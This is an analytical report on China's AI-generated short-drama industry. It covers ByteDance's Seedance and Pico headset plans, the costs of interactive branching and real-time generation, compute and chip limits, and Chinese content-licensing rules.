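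AI now makes most new short dramas. Cao Shumin, head of China's broadcasting regulator, counted about 550,000 micro and short dramas released from January to October, more than 94% of them AI-made. 邹 and 谭 cite industry figures that put the share above 95% in the first quarter but at 64% in the second, so the regulator and the industry may define the category differently.

Viewing has also shifted toward AI dramas, which the number of titles alone would not show, since a small team can release many that hardly anyone opens. Hongguo's users spent more time on AI dramas than on live-action ones in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *5个人里4个在看AI内容，红果员工：通吃男女老少，就是一款国民App* (2026), which draws on 36Kr. Out of every five viewers, two watch AI dramas with lifelike human characters, two watch 3D animation and one watches real actors.

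Few AI dramas make money. The analytics firm DataEye puts the break-even point at 50 million views, which only 1.3% of them reach. Zhu Muxue, who runs a production company, told 邹 and 谭 that a series costing 70,000 or 80,000 yuan sometimes brings in only a few hundred.

### How producers make dramas with Seedance

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes Qidian Interactive, a Wuxi studio that moved further into AI after Seedance 2.0 came out. Qidian's own software drafts an outline from trending topics within seconds. A team leader checks the outline before the software generates dialogue and storyboards. Staff place characters and objects in a 3D layout to fix their positions in the shot, and they keep faces, rooms and lighting setups in a library for reuse. They then write instructions for each shot. The instructions for a three-second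 shot of a man roaring and lunging for a pocket watch in a watch-repair shop specify even the lens.

A separate AI model then scores the project on more than ten criteria, such as pacing and the strength of the cliffhanger. On demanding projects, the team may spend hours or days refining what the generator produced almost at once. The newer Seedance 2.5 still requires this work. One creation tool can extend the model's clips to 90 seconds, long enough for a whole short episode, as 爱范儿's *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026) notes. Yet two of the outlet's staff needed 12 days to make one short film in the style of *Dune*, according to its *用 Seedance 2.5 拍《沙丘 3》，我们替你把 AI 短片的坑全都踩过了* (2026).

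Producers have given several figures for the price of a finished minute:

| Source | What the figure covers | Yuan per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Feihan, producer at 超维影像 | Platform fees for good suppliers, early 2026 | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Wang Feihan | A low-priced domestic order, autumn 2026 | 800 |
| Liang Jian, marketing chief at 光盒动力 | Platform fees in China and abroad | 700 to 1,200 |
| Liang Jian | Typical fee for a Hongguo commission | About 1,200 |
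| Xinhua | Computing for the science-fiction series *Guixu* | About 2,000 |

*Guixu* has 12 episodes of about eight minutes each. At about 2,000 yuan a minute, its computing came to roughly 192,000 yuan, almost the entire budget of 200,000. Its creator worked alone and presumably left wages out of the budget. Liang's company makes more than a hundred series a month. Wages are its largest cost, and computing accounts for only 15%. If its fees roughly cover its costs, it spends 105 to 180 yuan a minute on computing, less than a tenth of the rate for *Guixu*. Part of the difference may be that disaster scenes take many more attempts to generate than a scene of two people arguing in an office.

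Estimates of production time vary even more. Xinhua reports that a team can finish a 100-episode series in three days, while Liang gives 65 to 75 days from order to delivery, even after Seedance 2.5 saved about 20 days. The three-day figure may cover only generation.

ByteDance has a large short-drama business that doesn't depend on a real-time model. It can make money at several stages, from the novel to the video model to the advertising. In October it added a short-drama studio to Jimeng that combines script, characters, storyboards and video production, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026). Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, has said that film and short drama may prove a fairly small use of Seedance in the long run.

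### What a viewer can do in Seedance Space

差评's *真正把头戴设备玩明白的，可能是字节旗下的PICO…* (2026) describes a 180-degree version of *万妖图录*, an AI fantasy series about demons originally made for upright phone screens. In the new version, shown at Pico's launch in December, viewers could watch the hero or turn to look at what was beside him. Pico had brought in short-drama creators to rework this series and several others, including their artwork, camerawork and scripts.

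Seedance Space, the model for making such video, comes with two main tools. PICO Story, the consumer app, can work from a single sentence, turn real footage into a new world, or convert a classic film, optionally adding the user beside the stars. PICO Story Studio runs on a computer and lets professionals generate, edit and preview in one place. Lignel notes that Pico has not published prices for either tool or explained how it licenses the films.

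Users mainly influence the video before it starts, by deciding what to generate. Once it is playing, they can look around but can't take part. Li Xiaokai, who runs Pico, has described a larger aim of moving people from watching a story from outside to walking into it and interacting, according to 字母榜's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026). Pico's store already offers *不问凡尘*, described as an AI interactive experience, but ITBear lists it with the games and apps, separately from the immersive video.

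Even letting viewers look around a scene complicates the storytelling. On a phone, the director can cut to a hand slipping poison into a cup, and everyone sees it. In a 180-degree scene, some viewers will be looking elsewhere, so the director has to draw their attention with light, sound or movement, or hold the shot longer, which slows a format that depends on speed.

ByteDance's presenters said that a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs one fifteenth as much as conventional shooting with computer graphics and takes one fifth of the time, but they gave no breakdown. The saving is plausible. Xinhua reports that premium AI short dramas cost about a tenth as much as comparable live-action ones, and that a conventional production comparable to *Guixu* could cost up to 100 times more. But effects-heavy filming is expensive, and most Hongguo producers already use AI, so a comparison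 with an ordinary flat AI drama would be more useful to them. Seedance Space probably costs more than that, because it has to generate a much wider picture for each eye.

Pico also promised more than 3,000 minutes of immersive video at launch and at least an hour of new material a day. Reports disagree on how much of this is AI-generated:

- 李 called the whole launch collection AI-generated.
- 凤凰网科技 called it Seedance video, which means the same thing.
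- Lignel and ITBear called it only immersive video. ITBear added that it covers documentaries, science fiction, history and short dramas.

At the launch, Pico's staff told ITBear that the videos in the demonstration area, including a high tightrope walk, were filmed on location. Pico is also preparing an enhanced version of the BBC nature series *Planet Earth III*. If either belongs to the 3,000 minutes, the collection is a mixture. That seems most likely, but ByteDance has not published a breakdown. Someone watching at the average Hongguo user's pace would finish the 50-hour collection in 20 days, or in about 33 days if an hour of new video were added each day.

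### Filmed dramas with choices

Pico has announced a virtual-reality adaptation of *Black Mirror*, the series behind the best-known interactive film, *Black Mirror: Bandersnatch*, which Netflix released in December 2018. At certain moments, the viewer had about ten seconds to choose between two on-screen options with the remote control, and the software then played the matching segment. The producers shot about 150 minutes of material and divided it into 250 segments. A typical viewing lasted about 90 minutes.

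Netflix made around two dozen interactive titles before giving up on the form. It removed all but four in December 2024, saying the technology had served its purpose and was limiting the company's work in other areas. It removed *Bandersnatch* in May 2025.

Filmed interactive dramas have done well in China as computer games. *Love Is All Around*, a romantic comedy in which the player gets involved with six women, came out in October 2023 at about 42 yuan and sold more than a million copies. *Road to Empress*, set at the Tang court, also sold more than a million after its release in September 2025. In June 2025, a game about a man who takes revenge on romantic swindlers topped the Steam store's sales chart in China.

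The way people pay may explain much of the difference. Someone who buys a game expects to make decisions, whereas many Netflix subscribers want to sit back. The producer can also spend far more on each viewer, because one 42-yuan sale brings in as much, before the store's cut, as Hongguo would earn from showing that viewer advertising for 350 hours.

Producers need the money because branches multiply. Each two-way choice doubles the number of possible paths, so ten choices give

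2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths

Without any merging, the producer has to make one opening scene, two scenes after the first choice, four after the second, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 scenes

A viewer sees only 11 of the scenes. To save work, filmmakers bring the branches back together. For example, the heroine may accept or refuse an invitation, but either way she ends up at the same banquet. If the branches merge after every choice, the producer needs one opening and two versions of each later scene, or 21 scenes in all. The table assumes two-minute scenes and Liang's rate of 1,200 yuan a minute for Hongguo.

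| Structure | Scenes to make | Minutes to make | Cost in yuan | Minutes one viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choices | 11 | 22 | 26,400 | 22 |
| Branches merge after each choice | 21 | 42 | 50,400 | 22 |
| Branches never merge | 2,047 | 4,094 | 4.9 million | 22 |

If advertising brings in 0.12 yuan per hour of viewing, a million complete viewings would earn about 44,000 yuan before Hongguo takes its share. That would cover the cost of the story without choices and nearly cover the cost of the version whose branches merge. The version with the full tree of branches would need more than 100 million viewings to cover its cost.

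Merging branches makes the viewer's choices matter less. There are still 1,024 ways through the 21 scenes, but the heroine's decision to refuse the invitation hardly matters if the banquet goes ahead anyway. Filmmakers can store a few decisions and refer to them later. In *Bandersnatch*, the viewer's choice of breakfast cereal determines which advertisement appears on television later in the film. This is cheap to produce because it changes only one short detail. If all ten decisions had to affect the final scene, the producer would again need up to 1,024 versions of it.

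### Alibaba's HappyOyster

A model that generates the scene as the viewer watches would not need branches made in advance. Alibaba released one such model, HappyOyster, in April 2026. It has a roaming mode and a directing mode, and its intended uses include interactive films and game development, according to 字母榜. Judging by the names, roaming would let a viewer enter a scene, and directing would let them change what happens in it. Google's Genie 4 offers something similar by letting users type in events.

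HappyOyster scored poorly on following requests and on continuity in the StreamEval tests. The tested version was called Adventure, which is probably the roaming mode, so the first score may not reflect how well the directing mode follows requests. The continuity score is harder to excuse, because even a viewer who only walks through a banquet hall needs the guests and doors to stay where they were.

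### Before release, between episodes or during the scene

A producer can generate a drama before release, between episodes or while a scene plays. The timing determines how much a viewer can change and whether anyone can check the result before the viewer sees it.

| When the picture is made | What the viewer can change | Time available | Checking | Real-time model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
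| Before release | Which finished branch to watch | Days to months | Full editing and retakes | No |
| Between episodes | What happens in a later episode | Minutes to a week | Some editing and retakes | No |
| During the scene | What a character does now, or where the viewer goes | A fraction of a second | Almost none | Yes |

AI dramas on Hongguo and filmed interactive games belong in the first row. HappyOyster belongs in the last row, along with the plan 36Kr described to let Seedance users change a plot while they watch.

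Generation between episodes has received much less attention, although producers are already close to it. The team behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty* releases 100 episodes a week, and Xinhua reports that viewers' reactions help creators improve later episodes. Such a team could end Friday's episode with a vote on whether the soldiers should reveal themselves to the emperor, then make the chosen continuation over the weekend. Everyone would watch the same version, so the team would pay for only one.

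Viewers could also choose individually. A producer could generate a branch only when someone first picks it, then save it for others who make the same choice. In the ten-choice story, 100 viewers could reach at most 527 of the 2,047 scenes, and in practice far fewer, because many would choose alike. An app could hide the wait by having a choice in episode 5 take effect in episode 7. While the viewer watched episode 6 and perhaps an advertisement, the system would generate the new scene, check the faces and replace any bad shots.

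A continuation made in two minutes would be rougher than one made in a weekend. Someone would also have to write a story that still works whichever option the viewer chooses. AI drama needs official approval before production, which is easier to get for a few fixed branches than for an open-ended story. But none of this requires video that responds within a tenth of a second.

### What a live scene would add

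The clearest reason to generate video as a scene plays is to let viewers talk with the characters. A viewer could question a suspect, comfort the heroine or warn a soldier about an ambush, and the character could react to the exact words. Finished clips cannot cover everything people might say. Current models already handle such conversations fairly well for one character in front of a still camera, and the character replies in roughly a second.

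The harder problem is the plot. Suppose the writers of a series plan to reveal in episode 60 that the waitress at a family dinner owns the company, but a viewer tells the mother-in-law in episode 3. If she believes it, the next 57 episodes of humiliation and revenge lose their point. If she ignores it, the viewer learns that talking to her is useless. She could laugh it off as a rumour, which would work once or twice. The system would need to track what each character knows, and a writer would need to decide which secrets can come out early.

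A viewer could also walk through a scene, perhaps following a servant into the kitchen and overhearing something the family never learns. But they might then miss the heroine slapping her rival in the dining room. In *Sleep No More*, a theatre production in which the audience wanders through a building, the actors repeat their scenes several times an evening so that people can catch what they missed. A generated drama could repeat scenes too, or delay them until the viewer returns. Either approach suits a mystery that viewers explore for an hour better than a two-minute episode with a cliffhanger.

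### What it would cost the story

Editing would suffer most. Take a 90-second episode with 30 shots of three seconds each, and suppose that the generator gets each shot right 95% of the time. The chance that a live version has no bad shot is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

Before release, a producer can regenerate the bad shots and needs fewer than 32 attempts on average to get 30 good ones. A live system could delay the picture for a few seconds to check it, but each second of checking would add a second of awkward silence to a conversation.

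Pacing is just as easy to disrupt. Wang told 邹 and 谭 that AI dramas that take off on Douyin have to grab people within three seconds, and that they win through memorable scenes and lines. A finished episode can cut straight from an insult to a slap, but in a live scene the viewer may spend those seconds working out where to go.

Producers who can retake a shot still struggle to keep faces consistent. Xinhua lists inconsistent faces, shifting backgrounds and unnatural movement among the faults that break viewers' immersion. A drama needs several characters who can touch, fight and walk behind one another and still look the same 60 episodes later. They also have to act well. A producer can generate ten versions of a confession and use the best-acted one, but a live viewer sees the first version generated.

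Viewers would also no longer share the same story. A famous scene spreads on Douyin because everyone who follows the series recognises it. If the scene happened differently for each viewer, or never happened, they would have less to quote and argue about. Interactive games partly make up for this, because players compare endings and watch streamers make different choices. A weekly vote on the plot would avoid the problem, because everyone would still see the same version.

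Many viewers may not want the extra work of making decisions. Lucia describes short dramas as a way of filling time rather than saving it. Someone who watches two-minute episodes for 151 minutes a day reaches about 75 endings, and making a decision at each one would soon become tiring.

ByteDance could therefore produce the series in advance and generate only an optional extra scene live. After an episode, a viewer might get a minute alone with the villain in her office to ask why she forged the will. She would sit at her desk in front of a fixed camera, a setup that suits current models, and say only what the audience already knows. The conversation would not change the next episode, so viewers who skipped it would miss none of the plot.

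## Pico headsets, phones and the cost of generating for each user

Generating a private one-minute scene with a drama's villain for one viewer would cost about a third of a yuan on a rented data-centre chip, slightly more than Hongguo seems to earn in advertising from an average viewer in a whole day. ByteDance could spread the cost by sending the same generated video to thousands of people, as in a live stream. But Bloomberg's sources described a plan built around Pico headsets, which few people own. Each wearer would need a separate video because each looks around and moves differently.

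### The flywheel

Zhang Yiming was interested in virtual reality before world models. He named virtual reality as a promising field in his 2021 letter stepping down as chief executive, according to 字母榜, and the business magazine Caixin reported that he travelled to Weifang himself to negotiate the purchase of Pico. Bloomberg's sources, in the report carried by The Star, said he now sees the real-time model as a flywheel, in which growth in one business drives growth in the next. ByteDance's models and cloud computing would supply worlds to its content platforms and to Pico's headsets.

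The sources did not explain how use of these worlds would lead to better models. Presumably, people who enjoy them would come back, giving ByteDance income for computing and a reason to improve the models. They would also produce paired records of actions and pictures, which ordinary video lacks. If 5,000 people played for two hours each, ByteDance would have 10,000 hours of recordings, as much as the Rocket League model's developers collected. However, the pictures would include the model's own mistakes, so the recordings would be better evidence of what people try to do than of how real objects fall.

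The self-reinforcing cycle works only if generating in the cloud makes headsets cheaper, enough people own one, and the income covers the cost of computing.

### Whether the cloud makes headsets cheaper

According to Bloomberg, ByteDance wants to lower the upfront cost of virtual reality by moving the heavy computing to data centres, so that headsets could use weaker processors. Companies would then compete more on their models and content than on their hardware.

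Pico's newest headset, the Space Pro, has a regular price starting at 15,999 yuan and an introductory price of 13,499 yuan, or about $2,000, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026). Pico limited the introductory offer to 1,000 headsets a day for five days. 字母榜 calculates that the price is more than three times that of the previous model and still leaves Pico only a thin margin. Hayden (2026) reports in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year* that sales abroad should begin in 2027, probably at more than $2,000.

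Pico put the headset's computing in a separate unit that sits in a pocket or on a desk and connects by cable to the 264-gram part worn on the head. The unit holds the battery, 16 gigabytes of memory, a Snapdragon processor for graphics and a second, Pico-designed chip that handles data from 13 sensors. Pico had promised a main processor with twice the computing and graphics performance of the Pico 4 Ultra's, according to Luna (2026) in *Pico Space Pro Headset Spotted In Japanese Regulatory Filings*.

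The Space Pro is a poor test of the cloud idea, because Pico spent four years developing it and must have made most of the design decisions before the reported model existed. Pico's presenters also described it to 智东西 as a product made regardless of cost. A later headset could use a much cheaper processor, but the saving would be limited because it would still need sharp displays, lenses, cameras and tracking even if the picture came from the cloud. Pico has not published what each part costs.

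The Pico 4 Ultra, a cheaper headset that launched at 4,299 yuan in 2024, could probably show a generated world streamed from a data centre. ByteDance could then try the idea without waiting for a new headset.

### Why a headset still needs its own processor

The Space Pro refreshes its displays 90 times a second and shows each eye a separate picture. The reported model makes 20 frames a second, so each frame would have to last for four or five refreshes, or about 50 milliseconds. A phone can repeat the frame, but in a headset, a picture that stays still while the head turns makes the whole world seem to swing along with the head, which is a common cause of nausea.

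The size of the error is the speed of the turn multiplied by the delay. Suppose someone glances to the side at 100 degrees per second. The Space Pro shows an average of 40 pixels per degree across a view 105 degrees wide:

| Delay | What the figure covers | Error in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | Pico's figure for its own system, without the cloud | 1 degree, or 40 pixels |
| 50 milliseconds | The reported model, probably to generate one frame | 5 degrees, or 200 pixels |
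| 400 milliseconds | The model plus an allowance for the network | 40 degrees, over a third of the view |

*PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验* (成妍菁, 2026) reports a delay of 10 milliseconds for Pico's headset and its computing unit, which sense the wearer's movements and surroundings and update the displays. The world model's 50 milliseconds most likely describes work in a data centre. A single product could have both delays, with the local processor hiding the cloud's.

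The headset would do this by reprojection, which means measuring where the head is pointing just before each refresh and shifting the latest frame to match. If the cloud sends a picture wider than the wearer's view, the wearer can turn freely while the next frame is on its way. Seedance Space's 180-degree video already allows this.

Leaning or stepping forward is harder for the headset to handle. A nearby table should shift more than the wall behind it, so the headset needs the distance to each object. As the table shifts, it uncovers a strip of wall that wasn't in the generated frame, which the headset has to fill in. The cloud could send depth information and some of the hidden scenery, but the device would still have to track the head and redraw both eyes' views. 字母榜 likewise says that even with Volcano Engine's computing, a generated 3D world needs a local device with fast sensing, eye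 and hand tracking, and stereo graphics.

The amount of data is another reason to keep some processing local. Together, the two displays have about 27 million pixels. At 90 refreshes a second and 30 bits of colour per pixel, the uncompressed picture would take

27.3 million × 30 × 90 ≈ 74 billion bits per second

Pico's optical cable can carry 100 billion bits per second, whereas a fast home connection might carry 100 million. A data centre would therefore have to send a smaller, heavily compressed picture at a lower frame rate. Even with the world generated in the cloud, the unit in the wearer's pocket would still have to decode and enlarge the picture, then adjust it for head movement at each refresh.

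### How many people headsets can reach

Pico has had two million individual users in ten years, and many of them probably no longer use their headsets. Hongguo had 430 million users in September, more than 200 times as many, and Douyin has even more.

The whole headset market is small and shrinking. Manufacturers shipped 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, down 23.3% from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 字母榜. At that rate, they would need almost 200 years to supply one headset for each Hongguo user. Apple has reportedly paused a major redesign of its Vision Pro, Meta has given virtual reality a lower priority, and other companies are turning to lighter, cheaper AI glasses.

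Low prices alone have not solved this problem before. After buying Pico in 2021, ByteDance paid for advertising and subsidised content, much as it would to promote an app. The market grew more slowly than the company had hoped, and in late 2023 ByteDance stopped pursuing quick sales and kept a core team working on the technology.

A stronger argument for the flywheel is that a model that generates worlds on request could give headset owners more to do without waiting for studios. Studios avoid making things for headsets because few people own one, and few people buy one because there is little to do with it. The model could make the first evening with a headset much more interesting, but it would also have to give people a reason to use the headset in the second month. Li Xiaokai, who runs Pico, gave no sales target at the launch and said his team also cares about whether buyers keep using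 the device. Creators' work could give buyers a reason to do so, but Pico has not explained how it would share income with creators.

Pico may survive without a mass audience. It has about 13,000 business customers and works with more than 160 companies in robotics, a line of work that Li said had grown about tenfold in a year. Those customers could sustain the hardware business while ByteDance looks for an entertainment use, but they would do little for live streams or short dramas.

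Glasses could eventually reach more people, but ByteDance's are still in early research. Li said current glasses cannot provide an immersive story or a detailed sense of the surrounding space.

### What would work on a phone

A phone needs only one flat picture, which it can decode like any other video. The picture stays correct when the viewer's head moves, so the phone doesn't have to adjust it 90 times a second. At 20 frames a second, movement would look slightly less smooth than in a film.

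| Use | On a phone | What a headset would add |
|---|---|---|
| Live stream steered by its audience | Works fully, with comments, votes and gifts | A place inside the scene |
| Short generated game | Works with touch controls | Looking around and reaching for things |
| Drama with choices between episodes | Works fully | Very little |
| Conversation with a character | Works with the microphone | A life-size character |
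| Walking through a scene | Possible, but awkward on a small screen | Natural movement and a sense of scale |

Most of what ByteDance wants to offer could reach people through apps they already have. A Pico headset has a clear advantage only when viewers enjoy moving around themselves, as they might in a mystery they explore room by room. A live stream's audience could watch on phones even if the host wore a Space Pro to reach into a generated world.

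The investor Guo Tao told 李 he thought ByteDance would face considerable risk if it abandoned world models and people moved to another way of interacting. But he described world models as something ByteDance has to explore, not as a certain opportunity it must seize now. That would justify keeping Pico for experiments, but not making a mass entertainment business wait for headset sales.

### What an hour of viewing costs

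No source gives the cost of running ByteDance's model, but chip rental prices allow an estimate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put an Nvidia H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, or about 20 yuan at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. In mid-October, actual deals were at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

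For live generation, the calculation is

cost per viewing hour = number of chips × hourly price per chip ÷ number of viewers

The cost estimate assumes that one H100 generates one world, which the better research systems can do at modest picture quality, and that the chip is never idle. ByteDance's 2025 model needed eight H100s for 720p video, so the table also includes that case.

Suppose a finished episode lasts 90 seconds and consists of 18 five-second clips. Each attempt at a clip takes 50 minutes of chip time, the figure for the open model Wan2.1 on an older chip, and the producer makes five attempts to get a good one. The episode then uses 75 chip-hours and costs about 1,480 yuan at the H100 price. That is roughly 1,000 yuan per finished minute, between the computing costs of the cheap and expensive AI dramas on Hongguo. A million complete viewings add up to 25,000 hours.

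| What ByteDance generates | Viewers | Computing cost per viewing hour |
|---|---|---|
| A separate world on one H100 | 1 | 20 yuan |
| A separate 720p world on eight H100s | 1 | 158 yuan |
| A shared stream on one H100 | 10,000 | 0.002 yuan |
| A shared 720p stream on eight H100s | 10,000 | 0.016 yuan |
| A finished 90-second episode | 1 million | 0.06 yuan |

These figures leave out video delivery, staff, licences and profit. The live costs would double if the chips were idle half the time, which is likely for a service that needs spare capacity in the evening. Generating a separate view for each eye in a headset could double them again.

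The shared stream costs less per viewer than the finished episode, even though its audience is a hundredth of the size. A real-time model generates each picture quickly and only once, while the episode's producer pays for slow, careful generation and for four rejected versions of each clip. The stream will look worse, but computing costs are not an obstacle to it. If the episode gets 10,000 viewings instead of a million, its cost rises to about 6 yuan per viewing hour.

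### What each format could pay for

Short dramas are the only one of the three formats with a usable estimate of income per viewing hour, about 0.12 yuan from Hongguo's advertising. Generating a separate live drama for each viewer would cost about 165 times as much. If about 165 people watched the same picture, the advertising would cover the computing cost but leave nothing for the producer. Even if the cost of separate generation halved every year, it would take more than seven years to reach 0.12 yuan. GPU rents have recently risen, by 2.1% for an H100 and 14.7% for the newer H200 in the week to 28 November.

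A paid extra could work sooner. A minute alone with the villain costs about 0.33 yuan in computing, so ByteDance could sell it for one yuan or give it to paying subscribers. ByteDance could also offer the scene only after the last episode, when a fan is most likely to want it.

**Live streams** have no published figure for income per viewing hour, but the cost looks manageable for established hosts. A theatre company that received Douyin's maximum monthly guarantee of 18,000 yuan and streamed for two hours a day would pay about 1,200 yuan a month for one H100, or 9,500 for eight, which is more than half the guarantee. Six hours on one H100 cost about 120 yuan, a negligible amount for a sale like the one by Luo Yonghao's digital copy, which sold goods worth 55 million yuan. A typical host could afford much less. The industry's average revenue per active account is less than 6,000 yuan a year,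 which would pay for about 300 hours on one H100 if the host spent it on nothing else.

Cost is a harder problem for games than for the other uses, because players expect to control their own view. The 42 yuan that people paid for the filmed romance *Love Is All Around* would cover about two hours on one chip, and the developer would lose money on every hour after that. Mini-games depend largely on advertising and small purchases, and no published figure shows how much they earn per hour. Limiting a session to one minute keeps its cost to about 0.33 yuan. Google's similar limit on Genie 4 also keeps costs down, whatever the reason for it. If AI writes a game once and the phone then runs it, there is no generation cost during play.

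A headset owner, who has already spent at least 13,499 yuan, is a more promising customer for individually generated content than a Hongguo viewer. But someone who used a generated world for an hour a day would need about 7,200 yuan of computing a year, almost half the Space Pro's regular price. Pico's margin could not cover that, so ByteDance would have to charge a subscription or treat the cost as research. Pico's small audience is a weakness for the flywheel, but it would make an early trial affordable, since 5,000 such users would need only about 36 million yuan of computing a year.

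Developers have several ways to lower these costs. Some recent systems run on consumer graphics cards, though no phone has comparable power. A service could run several users' worlds on one chip, or show pre-generated video until the user does something that needs a live response. The estimates are based on market prices, and ByteDance may pay less because it buys on a huge scale and designs some of its own chips, or more because the best chips are hard for it to get.

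### ByteDance's computing budget and its limits

ByteDance can afford a serious attempt. It plans capital spending of more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) for 2026, as Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. An earlier plan set aside 160 billion yuan for AI. The increase reflects both a larger commitment to AI and higher memory chip prices, so some of the extra money buys no additional capacity. ByteDance has also arranged a $30 billion loan.

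This spending is already reducing ByteDance's profits. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, although revenue rose by about 30%. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, puts the net margin at about 16.7%, down from 26% in 2023.

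Even that budget would not cover separate generation for every Hongguo viewer. People spend roughly 166 billion hours a year on the app. Using one H100 per viewer for those hours would cost about 3.3 trillion yuan a year, more than 16 times ByteDance's planned capital spending. Generating 1% of the hours separately would cost 33 billion yuan, more than the 20 billion that Hongguo is thought to earn from advertising.

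Electricity and floor space would run short as well. On average, about 19 million people watch Hongguo at any moment, and one H100 for each of them would draw some 13 gigawatts in total at full power, before cooling. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity delivered in China, which would be about 5 gigawatts. ByteDance needs that capacity for everything else it does, including running its chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users.

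ByteDance also cannot freely buy the chips it wants. In November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says ByteDance is redirecting part of its 2027 Nvidia budget. The company plans to spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese suppliers. But Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and the American rules restrict Chinese chip designers' use of Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

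Spending more money does not quickly end these shortages. AI chips need packaging substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes Chinese chip companies competing for a limited supply. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030, equal to half its 2026 capital budget.

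The location of the chips matters more for real-time video than for training. A company can train a model in Malaysia and use it in Shanghai, but a player in Shanghai has to wait for every signal to travel to the chip and back. Light in optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to reach a chip 2,000 kilometres away and return, before any delay from network equipment. Foreign data centres would therefore be a poor substitute even without the new rules. Many of China's new data centres are also being built inland, far from the big coastal cities. The delay hardly matters for a stream whose viewers already wait several seconds, so ByteDance could run shared worlds wherever it has spare chips. Separate games and headset worlds would need chips close to their players, and ByteDance would have to take those chips from services that already have hundreds of millions of users.

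## Rules on content that is made while it is watched

Even with enough chips, ByteDance would face a legal difficulty in China, where regulators license online games before release and a regulator or platform must review every short drama before it goes out. A world generated while the viewer watches has no finished version to review beforehand. Live streams are the easiest of the three formats to combine with a real-time model because platforms supervise them on air, although the platform is still responsible for whatever the model generates.

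### What a game licence approves

An online game needs a licence from the National Press and Publication Administration before it can launch in China. The publisher submits a playable copy, the game's text and screenshots, and the list of words its chat filter blocks. Under the regulator's 2016 notice on mobile games, an expansion counts as a new work if it clearly changes the plot, tasks, maps or characters and comes out under an extended title. A generated game could change all of these from one session to the next. Its title would stay the same, so the rule might not strictly apply, but the rule is meant to stop players from getting a different game from the one reviewers saw.

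Licences are not especially scarce. The regulator approved 205 domestic games in November, according to Yicai's *国家新闻出版署：11月份205款国产网络游戏获批* (2026), and nearly 1,600 games in the first three quarters of the year, according to Securities Times' *9月209款游戏获版号 今年前三季度发放版号近1600个*. The harder problem is deciding what reviewers would play, because ten one-minute sessions of a fully generated game would show them ten minutes of content that no player will see again.

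Some games with generated content have obtained licences. NetEase's *Justice Mobile*, which launched in 2023, has characters that improvise their dialogue with a language model. Caixin's *拿版号、拿融资 ChinaJoy上的AI游戏长啥样？* (2026) reported in August that AI games at ChinaJoy, a Shanghai trade fair, had obtained licences, and that such games are reviewed differently from traditional ones. One game at the fair generated characters to suit each player's taste. Adding speech or a character to a world that developers have built is a much smaller step than generating the whole picture, and no game that generates the whole picture is known to have a licence.

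If an AI model writes a mini-game's code in advance, the maker can submit the game for approval like any other. Mini-games that earn money only from advertising have generally been able to launch on Chinese platforms without a licence. ByteDance could first try a fully generated game as an advertising-only mini-game, but it could not sell anything to players.

### How regulators review short dramas

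China's first dedicated rules for short dramas took effect on 1 September 2026. They apply to series with episodes under 20 minutes and a continuous plot, and they cover wearable devices as well as phones, so a drama on a Pico headset is included. Beijing News' *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026) carries the full text. The broadcasting regulator's notice of 17 August, which DoNews published, sets the budget limits for AI-made titles:

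| Class | AI drama | Before production | Review of the finished drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 800,000 yuan or more, or a sensitive subject at any budget | Filing with the regulator | Provincial or national regulator |
| Two | 300,000 to 800,000 yuan | Filing at the province's discretion | Provincial or national regulator |
| Three | Under 300,000 yuan | None | Platform |

Sensitive subjects include politics, the military, religion and the police. For a class-one drama, the producer submits a sample copy with picture, sound, subtitles and time codes, and the regulator has 20 days to decide. Dramas in the top two classes must be released exactly as approved. If the producer of a class-one drama changes a main character's role or the overall direction of the story, the filing process starts again.

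Most AI dramas on Hongguo cost far less than 300,000 yuan, so Hongguo itself reviews them. This gives ByteDance some leeway, because a producer who generates a new episode over the weekend can have it reviewed within the company. Hongguo blocked or removed 205 titles in February, many of them before release, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *微短剧有了统一“身份证”* (2026). But it must still check each title before broadcast and give it a programme number, which it couldn't do for a scene generated as the viewer speaks.

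A drama's subject can matter more to regulators than its budget. They might treat *Armed into the Song Dynasty* as a military drama because its heroes are soldiers, however little it costs. A weekly vote on the plot would be impractical if officials could take 20 days to review each new batch of episodes.

The August notice also covers interactive dramas, which it defines as having game-like features and several plots to choose from. It treats each one as a set of linked dramas under the same budget limits. The ten-choice story priced earlier would cost about 50,000 yuan if its branches merged, so the platform could review it itself. If they never merged, it would cost 4.9 million yuan and fall into class one, and a reviewer would need 68 hours to watch it. An open-ended conversation with a character has no list of branches.

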